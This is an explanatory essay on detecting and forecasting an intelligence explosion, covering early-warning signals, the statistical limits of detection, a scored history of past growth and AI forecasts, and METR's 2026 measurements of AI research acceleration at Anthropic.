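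A collapse can also come without the usual signals, as Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) found in fairly simple ecological models in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*. Recovery slows in a particular combination of quantities, such as the balance between young and adult animals, and someone who measures a different combination may see no warning. Knowing what to measure requires knowing how the system is about to fail, which people often learn only afterwards. A recent review, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, recommends using the signals to suggest hypotheses, not to make definite predictions.

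### Sandpiles and earthquakes

Some systems may never approach a critical point because they are always at one. In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld described a simple model of a sandpile on a grid. Grains land one at a time on random squares. Any square that collects four grains topples and passes one to each neighbour, which may make the neighbours topple too. Grains that cross the edge disappear. New grains steepen a flat pile and avalanches flatten one that is too steep, so the pile settles by itself into a state where the next grain might move nothing or start an avalanche across the whole grid. The physicists called this self-organised criticality.

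Many physicists think the Earth's crust behaves in a similar way. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. Roughly fifteen earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more strike each year worldwide, and about one of magnitude 8 or more. If those of magnitude 8 or more strike independently, the chance of at least one in any year is about 63%. Seismologists can therefore estimate the odds of a large earthquake in a region over decades, which is enough for writing building codes, but they can't say when the next one will come. In 1985, American seismologists forecast that an earthquake of about magnitude 6 would strike Parkfield, California, by 1993, because such earthquakes had come there about every 22 years. It came in 2004, and the dense network of instruments around the fault recorded no clear warning.

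AI research differs from a geological fault in two ways. There is no record of past intelligence explosions from which to estimate how often they occur, so forecasters lack even the odds that seismologists have. But automation is pushing the field towards the threshold, and a system approaching a threshold can give signs that a system permanently at one can't. Burtsev's model does contain a weak form of self-organisation, since rapid progress uses up the easier discoveries and pulls the reproduction number *R* back down, but nobody has shown that this keeps AI research near the threshold.

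### Disturbing a laboratory

For a laboratory, a disturbance might be a lucky discovery, a chip shortage or a delay like the six weeks by which Anthropic postponed a training run. Recovery would mean returning to the path the laboratory would otherwise have followed. Burtsev's equation for a laboratory that gets slightly ahead describes exactly this. If the delay in the feedback is short enough to ignore, the lead fades at the rate

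*m* = *vσ*(1 − *R*),

where *v* is the speed of progress and *σ* is how quickly research gets harder. As *R* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a lead takes five times as long to fade, so there is critical slowing down in principle.

But *m* also depends on *v*, the speed of progress. If *R* rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while *v* doubles, *m* doesn't change. A laboratory could therefore get halfway to the threshold with no slowing to detect. An observer would have to correct for the speed of progress and know the path the laboratory was expected to follow.

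The data record would also be far too short. Suppose autocorrelation between monthly readings rises from 0.8 to 0.9. By the usual formula for sampling error, telling the two apart with reasonable confidence takes about 220 readings at each level, or 18 years of data before the change and 18 after it. Daily readings would shorten each period only to about 16 years, because precision depends on how many recoveries the observer sees.

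Disturbing the system deliberately would be quicker. Scheffer and colleagues note that a small push can show how fast a system recovers without risk of tipping it. A company could give randomly chosen teams extra computing power for a month, much as Ho and Whitfill propose, and measure how long the teams' advantage lasts. Because teams share discoveries, the company would have to track how the advantage spreads as well as how it fades.

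### How soon an ideal observer could tell

An observer could try to detect the acceleration itself instead of the approach to the threshold. Li and colleagues calculated how long this takes in their model of randomly arriving improvements. Their conditions favour the observer, who sees every improvement as it arrives and knows both the initial rate of arrival and how strong any acceleration would be. After a fixed number of improvements, the observer has to decide between steady exponential progress and acceleration, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case.

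If progress is accelerating, each improvement raises the arrival rate by a small fraction, ℓ. After *k* improvements the rate is about *k*ℓ higher than it would be under steady progress. A single random wait is weak evidence about the rate, and its weight is proportional to the square of the difference, (*k*ℓ)², for the same reason that a coin with half the bias takes four times as many tosses to expose. Over *n* improvements the evidence adds up to about

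ℓ²(1² + 2² + … + *n*²) ≈ ℓ²*n*³/3.

For 5% errors this total has to reach about 10.8. Solving for *n* gives

*n* ≈ 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3).

With 1% improvements and GovAI's *e* of 0.39, ℓ is 0.0039 and the formula gives 129. The exact answer is 130.

The results show that small steps are much better for the observer. If improvements are an eighth of the size, the observer needs four times as many, but they arrive eight times as often, so the observer can decide in half the time. Months are counted from full automation of AI research, and the time left is measured to the model's blow-up.

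| Each improvement | Number needed | Decision after | Speed of progress by then | Average time left | 5% to 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 1.7 times the initial speed | 10.1 months | 9.4–10.8 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 3 times | 5.6 months | 4.4–6.9 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 11 times | 1.7 months | 0.9–2.8 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 90 times | 0.3 months | 0.1–0.6 months |

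If improvements come in steps of 1%, a government would have most of a year to respond, but if each one is a doubling, the observer doesn't reach a decision until research is eleven times as fast and the explosion is well under way.

Growth just above a threshold is slow, as it was in Fermi's pile, so it is harder to detect but less urgent. If *e* were 0.1 instead of 0.39, an observer of 1% improvements would need about 320 of them, over nearly 18 months, to detect the growth, but would then have almost four years left.

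### Why real observers would do worse, or better

Nobody has the ideal observer's knowledge. An observer who had to estimate the initial rate from the same data would need about 1.6 times as many improvements, according to a calculation that Li and colleagues present as likely but unproved. With 1% improvements, that would delay the decision from 6.6 months to about nine. If the strength of the acceleration were also unknown, no fixed number of improvements would be enough, because some accelerations would be too slight to detect with that many. The observer also wouldn't know when the acceleration began. Testing after every improvement makes a false alarm more likely, so the observer would have to demand stronger evidence and wait longer for it.

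Real improvements are hard even to count. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error. An observer could have counted 722, 719 or 372 discoveries, and would have given them all the same release date regardless of when the model found them. Outsiders who see only published models and papers have the same difficulty counting and dating advances in AI research, and they learn of them weeks or months late.

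The limit applies only to observers who rely on arrival times, though. A better statistic can't extract more from the same list of dates, but other evidence can help. Reactor operators can tell that the neutron count will rise before it does, because they can see how far out the control rod is. For AI research, the nearest equivalents are the share of research tasks that AI systems do unaided, the time needed to train and install a new model, and experiments on how output responds to labour and chips. A company that knew these well could expect an acceleration before it appeared in the record of improvements. Outsiders could too, if companies reported the figures.

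### Ripples before a singularity

The physicist Didier Sornette has proposed a more unusual warning sign for ruptures in materials and crashes in stock markets. Some processes that approach a finite-time singularity also oscillate, and each oscillation is shorter than the last by the same ratio. If peaks came on days 0, 50 and 75, the gap between them would be halving, so the next peak would come on day 87.5 and the series would converge on day 100. These oscillations are called log-periodic because they are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of the time remaining. An observer who detected them early could calculate the date of the singularity.

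Equal-sized improvements in the model of Li and colleagues produce this kind of pattern, since each one multiplies the pace of all later progress by the same factor. But the ripples are tiny. For doublings, the average rate of arrival rises and falls by about 3 parts in 10¹⁵, and distinguishing that from chance would take something like 10²⁹ improvements. For tenfold improvements the ripple is still only about 0.02%, and it reaches 11% only if every improvement makes research ten times as fast. Li and colleagues also had to measure time backwards from the blow-up and average over many imaginary histories, whereas a real observer has one history and doesn't know when the blow-up will come. Any ripples reported in AI progress are therefore due to chance or to some other cause.

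### The fire alarm

A warning also has to persuade people to act. Yudkowsky argued in an essay that no event would persuade people to act on artificial general intelligence. His employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter*.

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a 1968 experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thinks people in groups hesitate because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everybody hears it and knows the others have too, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

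Yudkowsky expected many signs of progress in AI, but none that would make people agree that general AI was close. People can always interpret a milestone as proof that the task was easier than they thought. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, for example, observers learned more about chess than about general intelligence. Researchers can't rely on their own sense of difficulty either, because their job is to work on whatever is still hard. At one conference, most of a panel of eminent researchers agreed that general AI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked the panel to name the least impressive thing that AI certainly wouldn't do within two years, and after a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He predicted that this uncertainty would last until general AI had almost arrived.

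A commenter on the essay compared the situation to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Even just before the successful roll, the player still expects to need twenty more. The comparison fits a search for one missing idea better than it fits the steady improvement of known methods.

Grace (2021) replied that even real fire alarms seldom work the way Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed where they were even though an alarm was ringing. Grace thinks societies usually respond to danger through accumulating evidence, growing discussion and a few people willing to risk embarrassment early. Fear of embarrassment makes the response slower than it should be but doesn't stop it.

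Events in 2026 fit Yudkowsky's account of how people argue about warning signs and Grace's account of how they respond. In August, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026) quoted an industry leader as saying "We are in the Singularity". In September, a day after several Anthropic employees warned publicly that AI might kill billions of people within years, Newport (2026) replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that superintelligence was many key innovations away and might not be possible. Although there was still no sign that everyone accepted, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had already signed a letter asking for the means to slow down, and Anthropic later delayed a training run.

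Another commenter on the essay pointed out that people leave buildings when an alarm rings partly because they practised it at school. Even a signal that people could dispute can be good enough if they have agreed beforehand how to respond to it. AI companies have begun to set thresholds of this kind for their own models. Because the detection results depend on the size of improvements, a government that wanted a threshold should probably tie it to the pace of research inside the companies, and set it low enough that some false alarms are expected.

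## How have past forecasts fared?

People have put dates on runaway growth since at least 1960, so some forecasts can now be checked. A forecast is wrong if the event does not happen on the date or within the range the forecaster gave, or if the process the forecast relies on stops working as assumed. It is unstable if the forecaster keeps moving the date by more than new evidence justifies. Other forecasts cannot yet be scored, because the date has not come or nobody agreed on what would count as the event.

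### The doomsday equation

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, announced in the journal *Science* that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues trace finite-time singularities in growth models back at least to this paper. Its equation for the population *N* in year *t* was

*N* = 179 billion/(2026.87 − *t*)^0.99.

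Von Foerster's group reasoned that people cooperate and invent, so a larger population finds ways to grow faster. In their equation, the percentage growth rate is almost proportional to the population. This is the growth equation for AI software with *e* close to 1. Each halving of the time left roughly doubles the population.

Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted their equation to estimates of world population covering two thousand years. Its results are within about 15% of modern figures for 1750, 1900 and 1950, but only about half the usual estimate for the year 1. They put the uncertainty in the predicted date at about five years either way. They probably didn't mean the exact day seriously, since it would be von Foerster's 115th birthday.

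The day passed with a little over eight billion people alive, but the equation had failed decades earlier. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the blow-up formula, 1/(*eg*), to each year's actual growth rate.

| Year | Population on the equation | Actual population | Actual growth rate | Blow-up date that this growth rate implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 2.1% | 2017 |
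| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 1.8% | 2035 |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 1.7% | 2048 |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 1.3% | 2076 |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 1.2% | 2093 |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 1.0% | 2119 |

The equation needs the population growth rate to keep rising, but the rate peaked in the 1960s. Families were having fewer children as incomes rose and child mortality fell. The same change had begun in France before 1800, but it hardly showed in totals for the whole world. In 1990 the world's population was still larger than the equation predicted, so comparing only the totals would have made the forecast seem cautious.

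The forecast was therefore wrong, and a careful observer could have known it more than forty years before the date. The five-year margin covered only the scatter of the data around the curve. It left out the chance that the curve would stop applying, which data from before 1960 could not have measured. Someone testing a forecast of an intelligence explosion should likewise check both whether AI systems are as capable as the forecast implied and whether the quantity that is supposed to drive the explosion, such as the returns to research, is behaving as the forecast assumed.

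In a 2001 paper, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted similar curves to economic output and stock prices as well as population, and included the log-periodic ripples that Sornette looks for before crashes. They dated the singularity to 2052, give or take ten years. They knew that population growth had peaked around 1970, and took this as a sign that the world was already entering a new regime and would not reach a literal infinity. Their forecast will therefore be hard to score even in 2062, because a slowdown would support it about as much as an acceleration would.

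David Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, added random shocks to the growth curve in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), so his model gives a distribution of dates. He fitted it to estimates of the world's total economic output since 10,000 BC, and most of these fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions. In the fitted model, an explosion in which output becomes infinite is almost inevitable, with a median date of 2047. Roodman read the infinity as a sign that the economy is unstable over the long run, not as something that would happen. His date can't be scored yet either, but growth should speed up as a singularity approaches, and world output has grown at a steady rate of roughly 3% a year for decades.

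### Good and Vinge

In 1965, Good judged that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. None did, though a single miss is weak evidence against a probabilistic forecast. He expected the machine to rely on a huge network of artificial neurons working in parallel, which now looks like a good guess about the method.

Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. In response to a complaint that enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, he added fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. His main evidence was the steady progress of computer hardware. No such intelligence existed in 2023, though whether the means did is debatable. His range has four years left. It is wide, but it did exclude some dates, and many forecasters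 now expect the event within its last few years.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, is a scenario in which AI systems take over coding, then AI research, and become superintelligent during 2027. Many readers took this as a confident prediction for that year. Scott Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and that other team members had medians later in the decade or in the early 2030s. He suggested treating the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for speed.

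*AI 2027* used 2027 because it was Kokotajlo's most likely single year, which is usually earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 and 2029 12% each, and spreads the rest over later years and "never". The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 is only 44%, so the median is after 2029. In early 2026, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median and reported a long delay. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected them and listed the medians that Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland had given over the years for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

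| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | What moved them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 | Kokotajlo joined OpenAI; Lifland had badly underestimated progress on two tests |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | For Lifland, probably faster progress such as GPT-4 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | New models of the remaining steps, which shortened Lifland's forecast and lengthened Kokotajlo's |
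| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than the scenario; early results from a revised model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | Faster progress by coding agents |

Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts moved even more. His answers to forecasting questions implied a median of roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. By November 2020, he gave a 50% chance of passing a point of no return by 2030.

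The scenario also contained predictions precise enough to grade. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that the measurable quantities were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%. By August the estimates ranged from 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging. Some predictions were too low. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

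During 2026 the AI Futures Project also forecast an earlier milestone, an "automated coder", which a company would value more than all its human software engineers. Between January and April, Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
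|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They also announced that their forecasts would now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Popper approved of conditional predictions like these, but they are harder to score. If governments slow AI research and the milestone comes late, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong.

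On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) again revised their forecasts sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's evidence of how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which predicted the fastest progress, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

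The scenario's central events can't be scored before the end of 2027. The median forecasts behind it, though, look unstable. In under two years, Kokotajlo's moved from 2027 to the end of 2030, then most of the way back toward 2027.

Forecasters should revise their probabilities when they learn something, but a result that economists have used to test forecasters limits how much they should revise on average. If someone's probabilities for an event are sound, the squares of all their changes, up to the moment the event happens or fails to happen, add up on average to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the first probability. Starting from 50%, that is 0.25. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 80%, down to 40% and back to 80% has already reached 0.41. One such case could be bad luck, but an average that high over many questions would show that the forecaster was overreacting. Kokotajlo and Lifland have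 mostly published medians for a few related milestones, which is too little data for this test. Lifland's range in August also ran from 2027 to 2070, so a later move within that range would not contradict his forecast.

Mowshowitz makes the opposite complaint. He argues that many people who revised their forecasts in November should have done so earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. If so, anyone could have predicted the direction of the revision, which should be impossible for a well-run forecast. He puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

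### What AI researchers expect

Forecasters who use the same model may share its mistakes, so it helps to ask people who work on the systems. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Each interview took 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, what could stop it, and what risks would follow.

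Most of them described the same route, in which AI first helps with code, then takes over parts of the research, and finally runs whole projects. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. But 16 doubted explosive growth on technical grounds, most often because of limited computing power. They also disagreed about how long everything would take.

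Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path through incremental improvements. Academics more often expected obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while a PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a field. The researchers disagreed about whether the self-improvement loop needs an idea nobody has had yet, and the answer affects the date of an intelligence explosion more than any growth rate does.

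Company researchers thought academics disagreed because they hadn't seen how quickly earlier objections had failed. One academic said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics pointed out that companies that depend on investors have reason to exaggerate. Both explanations could be true, and neither shows who is right about the path.

The study wasn't designed to measure the opinion of the field. Only 14% of those invited took part, ten of the 25 participants came through referrals and personal connections, and Field alone devised the categories for sorting the answers. The study also didn't collect a probability or a date from each person, so nobody can score it for accuracy. One company researcher did make a checkable forecast. He assumed that the length of software task AI can complete doubles every four months, and thought five more doublings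 would bring it to 40 hours, which implies the spring of 2027.

### The surge in mathematics

Mathematics, a neighbouring field, gave forecasters a test in 2026. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and only one had been solved by 2025. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have said the time to panic was when an AI solved one of these problems.

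Hardly anyone expected it soon. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers put an achievement of this kind 27 years away, in about 2050 (VentureBeat, *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*). In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a later median date, about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one, which is a slightly easier target. In June 2026 the median on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, though only 17 people had forecast and the question also required publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

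In September 2026, an OpenAI system settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It took 88 hours, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Hundreds of other results followed in October. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November.

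The survey medians were too late by more than twenty years. Benjamin Todd, who had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, calls his estimate "woefully off". The mathematician Daniel Litt bet in March 2025 that AI would not write papers as good as the best human ones by 2030. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported in August 2026 that he had conceded. One forecast got the timing about right. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, but a different company did it.

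Official scores may not reflect any of this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute does, and that Clay's rules require at least two years after publication. He therefore gave a 2% chance for 2027, and a solution from September 2026 can't be accepted in time to count against that forecast. For 2030 he gave 40%, while the medians for both the experts and the panel's superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) were about 20%. If Clay accepts the solution by then, his penalty under the usual squared-error rule will be 0.6² = 0.36, compared with 0.8² = 0.64 for someone who said 20%.

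The surge was abrupt, but it had precursors. In 2023, by Patel's account, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they solved hardly any problems from a high-school competition, and in 2025 they reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they were solving open problems, but mostly ones that few people had tried. Less than a year later they had solved the most famous open problems.

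Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, also rose ahead of the results. In August 2025 Todd forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts. AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025, so a forecaster who checked the scores that winter would have known that progress was a year ahead of expectations. The score reached 94% by September 2026. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and having new insights. Fermi knew how his neutron count depended on the distance to the critical point, but nobody had a way to convert a test score into a date for solving an open problem.

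AI forecasts have been both too high and too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group whose forecasts for that year were somewhat too high, but cautions against drawing strong conclusions from this. Todd found that, over the eighteen months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and AI experts less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He estimated that what the leaders promised in six months took six to eighteen. That is a better record than most people would have expected, although anyone who always predicts rapid progress will look better during a period of it.

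Patel thinks AI will make the same kind of progress in AI research as it has in mathematics. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but by November he expected it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence of AI systems coming up with powerful new questions rather than proving things. Patel replies that AI systems solved a Millennium problem without that ability, and that AI companies care less about new theory than about which training method works best.

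Patel's reply is a good one, but results are much easier to check in mathematics than in AI research. A computer can verify a formal proof quickly and with little computing power, whereas finding out whether a new training method works at full scale can take months and a great many chips. An equally sudden gain in AI research ability could therefore take longer to speed up progress.

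## What do measurements inside AI laboratories show?

The forecasters who shortened their timelines in November 2026 did so mainly because of measurements METR had made inside Anthropic. Earlier estimates of how output responds to research labour relied on counts of published papers, so data from inside a leading company were a clear improvement. But besides the current pace of progress, a forecaster has to know why it changed and whether each gain makes the next one come sooner.

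### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal records of test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR didn't try the unreleased models itself and relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

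The main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines the results of many tests. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The real uncertainty is larger than that interval. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only errors in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Other assumptions gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. The same problem arises with a chess program whose progress is steady in Elo points but exponential in its odds of winning.

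METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. The team guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that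 took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. According to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and internal forecasts. A forecaster would need much the same information to estimate the returns to research, *r*. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

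### A jump, a late start or a lasting change

Anthropic's scores jumped with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated that the company had made more than eight months of ordinary progress in two, and asked whether this was a temporary boost or a new trend. It was reasonable to be unsure that spring. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

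Results from later models mostly count against the suggestion that there was only a jump, with no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single step at Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise. The unreleased models that METR added don't fit that account, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. There could still have been both a jump and a faster pace afterwards. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well.

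Anthropic may instead have sped up because it benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did, and this explanation is harder to dismiss. In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's assessment appeared, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's scores also began rising about twice as fast, but in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Hardly anyone credited coding agents for that speedup, because they weren't good enough then. Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025, so each company has sped up once. Epoch AI also linked the earlier acceleration, which it found in three of four measures, to reasoning models.

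METR's own figures give this some support. When the team included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to tests than other companies' are. If the earlier scores were too low, they account for part of the apparent acceleration.

METR presumably had reasons for preferring AI assistance as the explanation, but Anthropic redacted them. If Anthropic was catching up, its pace should settle at the new level, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI assistance is the main cause, the pace should rise again as AI systems take over more of the work, unless the growing difficulty of finding new ideas cancels the gain.

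### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss is independent of test scores. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from the company's own codebase. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity, which fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

That ratio is so high partly because earlier progress was slow. Under the scaling law, loss falls seven times as fast only if the logarithm of effective compute grows at least seven times as fast. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, it would now have to grow at least ten-million-fold a year, which is hard to believe. If it had been growing by only 50% a year, it would have to grow about 17-fold (1.5⁷), which is much easier to believe.

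In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that something like the second case happened. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem with a model known internally as Spud, released around March 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research producing results at once. OpenAI could then catch up quickly by applying existing methods and computing power it already had. If so, the curve should flatten once OpenAI has caught up. The published points don't yet cover enough time after February to test this.

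OpenAI's loss has broken from its trend, but test scores on Epoch AI's index and another index, MCI, have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis that METR published on 5 December to explain the difference. METR suggests that models may differ in how well they use long outputs. Loss measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text, whereas most tests let it write many fragments before answering. A model could therefore get much better at prediction without improving as much on the tests. METR describes the note as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual research.

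More data of this kind may follow. Pachocki proposed that companies set shared limits on loss and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. On 4 December Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. A second published series helps, though outsiders can't compare the two directly if the companies measure loss on different text.

### How much faster are the researchers?

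The laboratories also publish figures on how they use AI, and these have risen faster than progress has. At Anthropic, the share of internal research and development work that AI does with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August. If that 26% had been typical work and now took no human time, the same staff could do only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as much. But AI also speeds up the work that people still supervise closely, so the total gain could be larger.

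The date at which this share reaches 90% depends on the curve used to extrapolate it. A straight line through the two figures gives September 2027. An S-curve, in which the odds of a task being in the lightly supervised group grow by the same factor each month, gives about January 2027. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The remaining tasks are probably harder, which is a reason to distrust both curves.

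Other figures measure the quantity of code or staff impressions. Anthropic reported that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but said this almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain. Staff also told the company that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to define such claims precisely and suggested that an outside group interview the staff instead. By October, staff reported an average gain of about twelvefold in informal emoji polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

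A twelvefold increase in researchers can be consistent with a doubling of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from the doubling and calculates, in three steps, an increase in researchers close to twelvefold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

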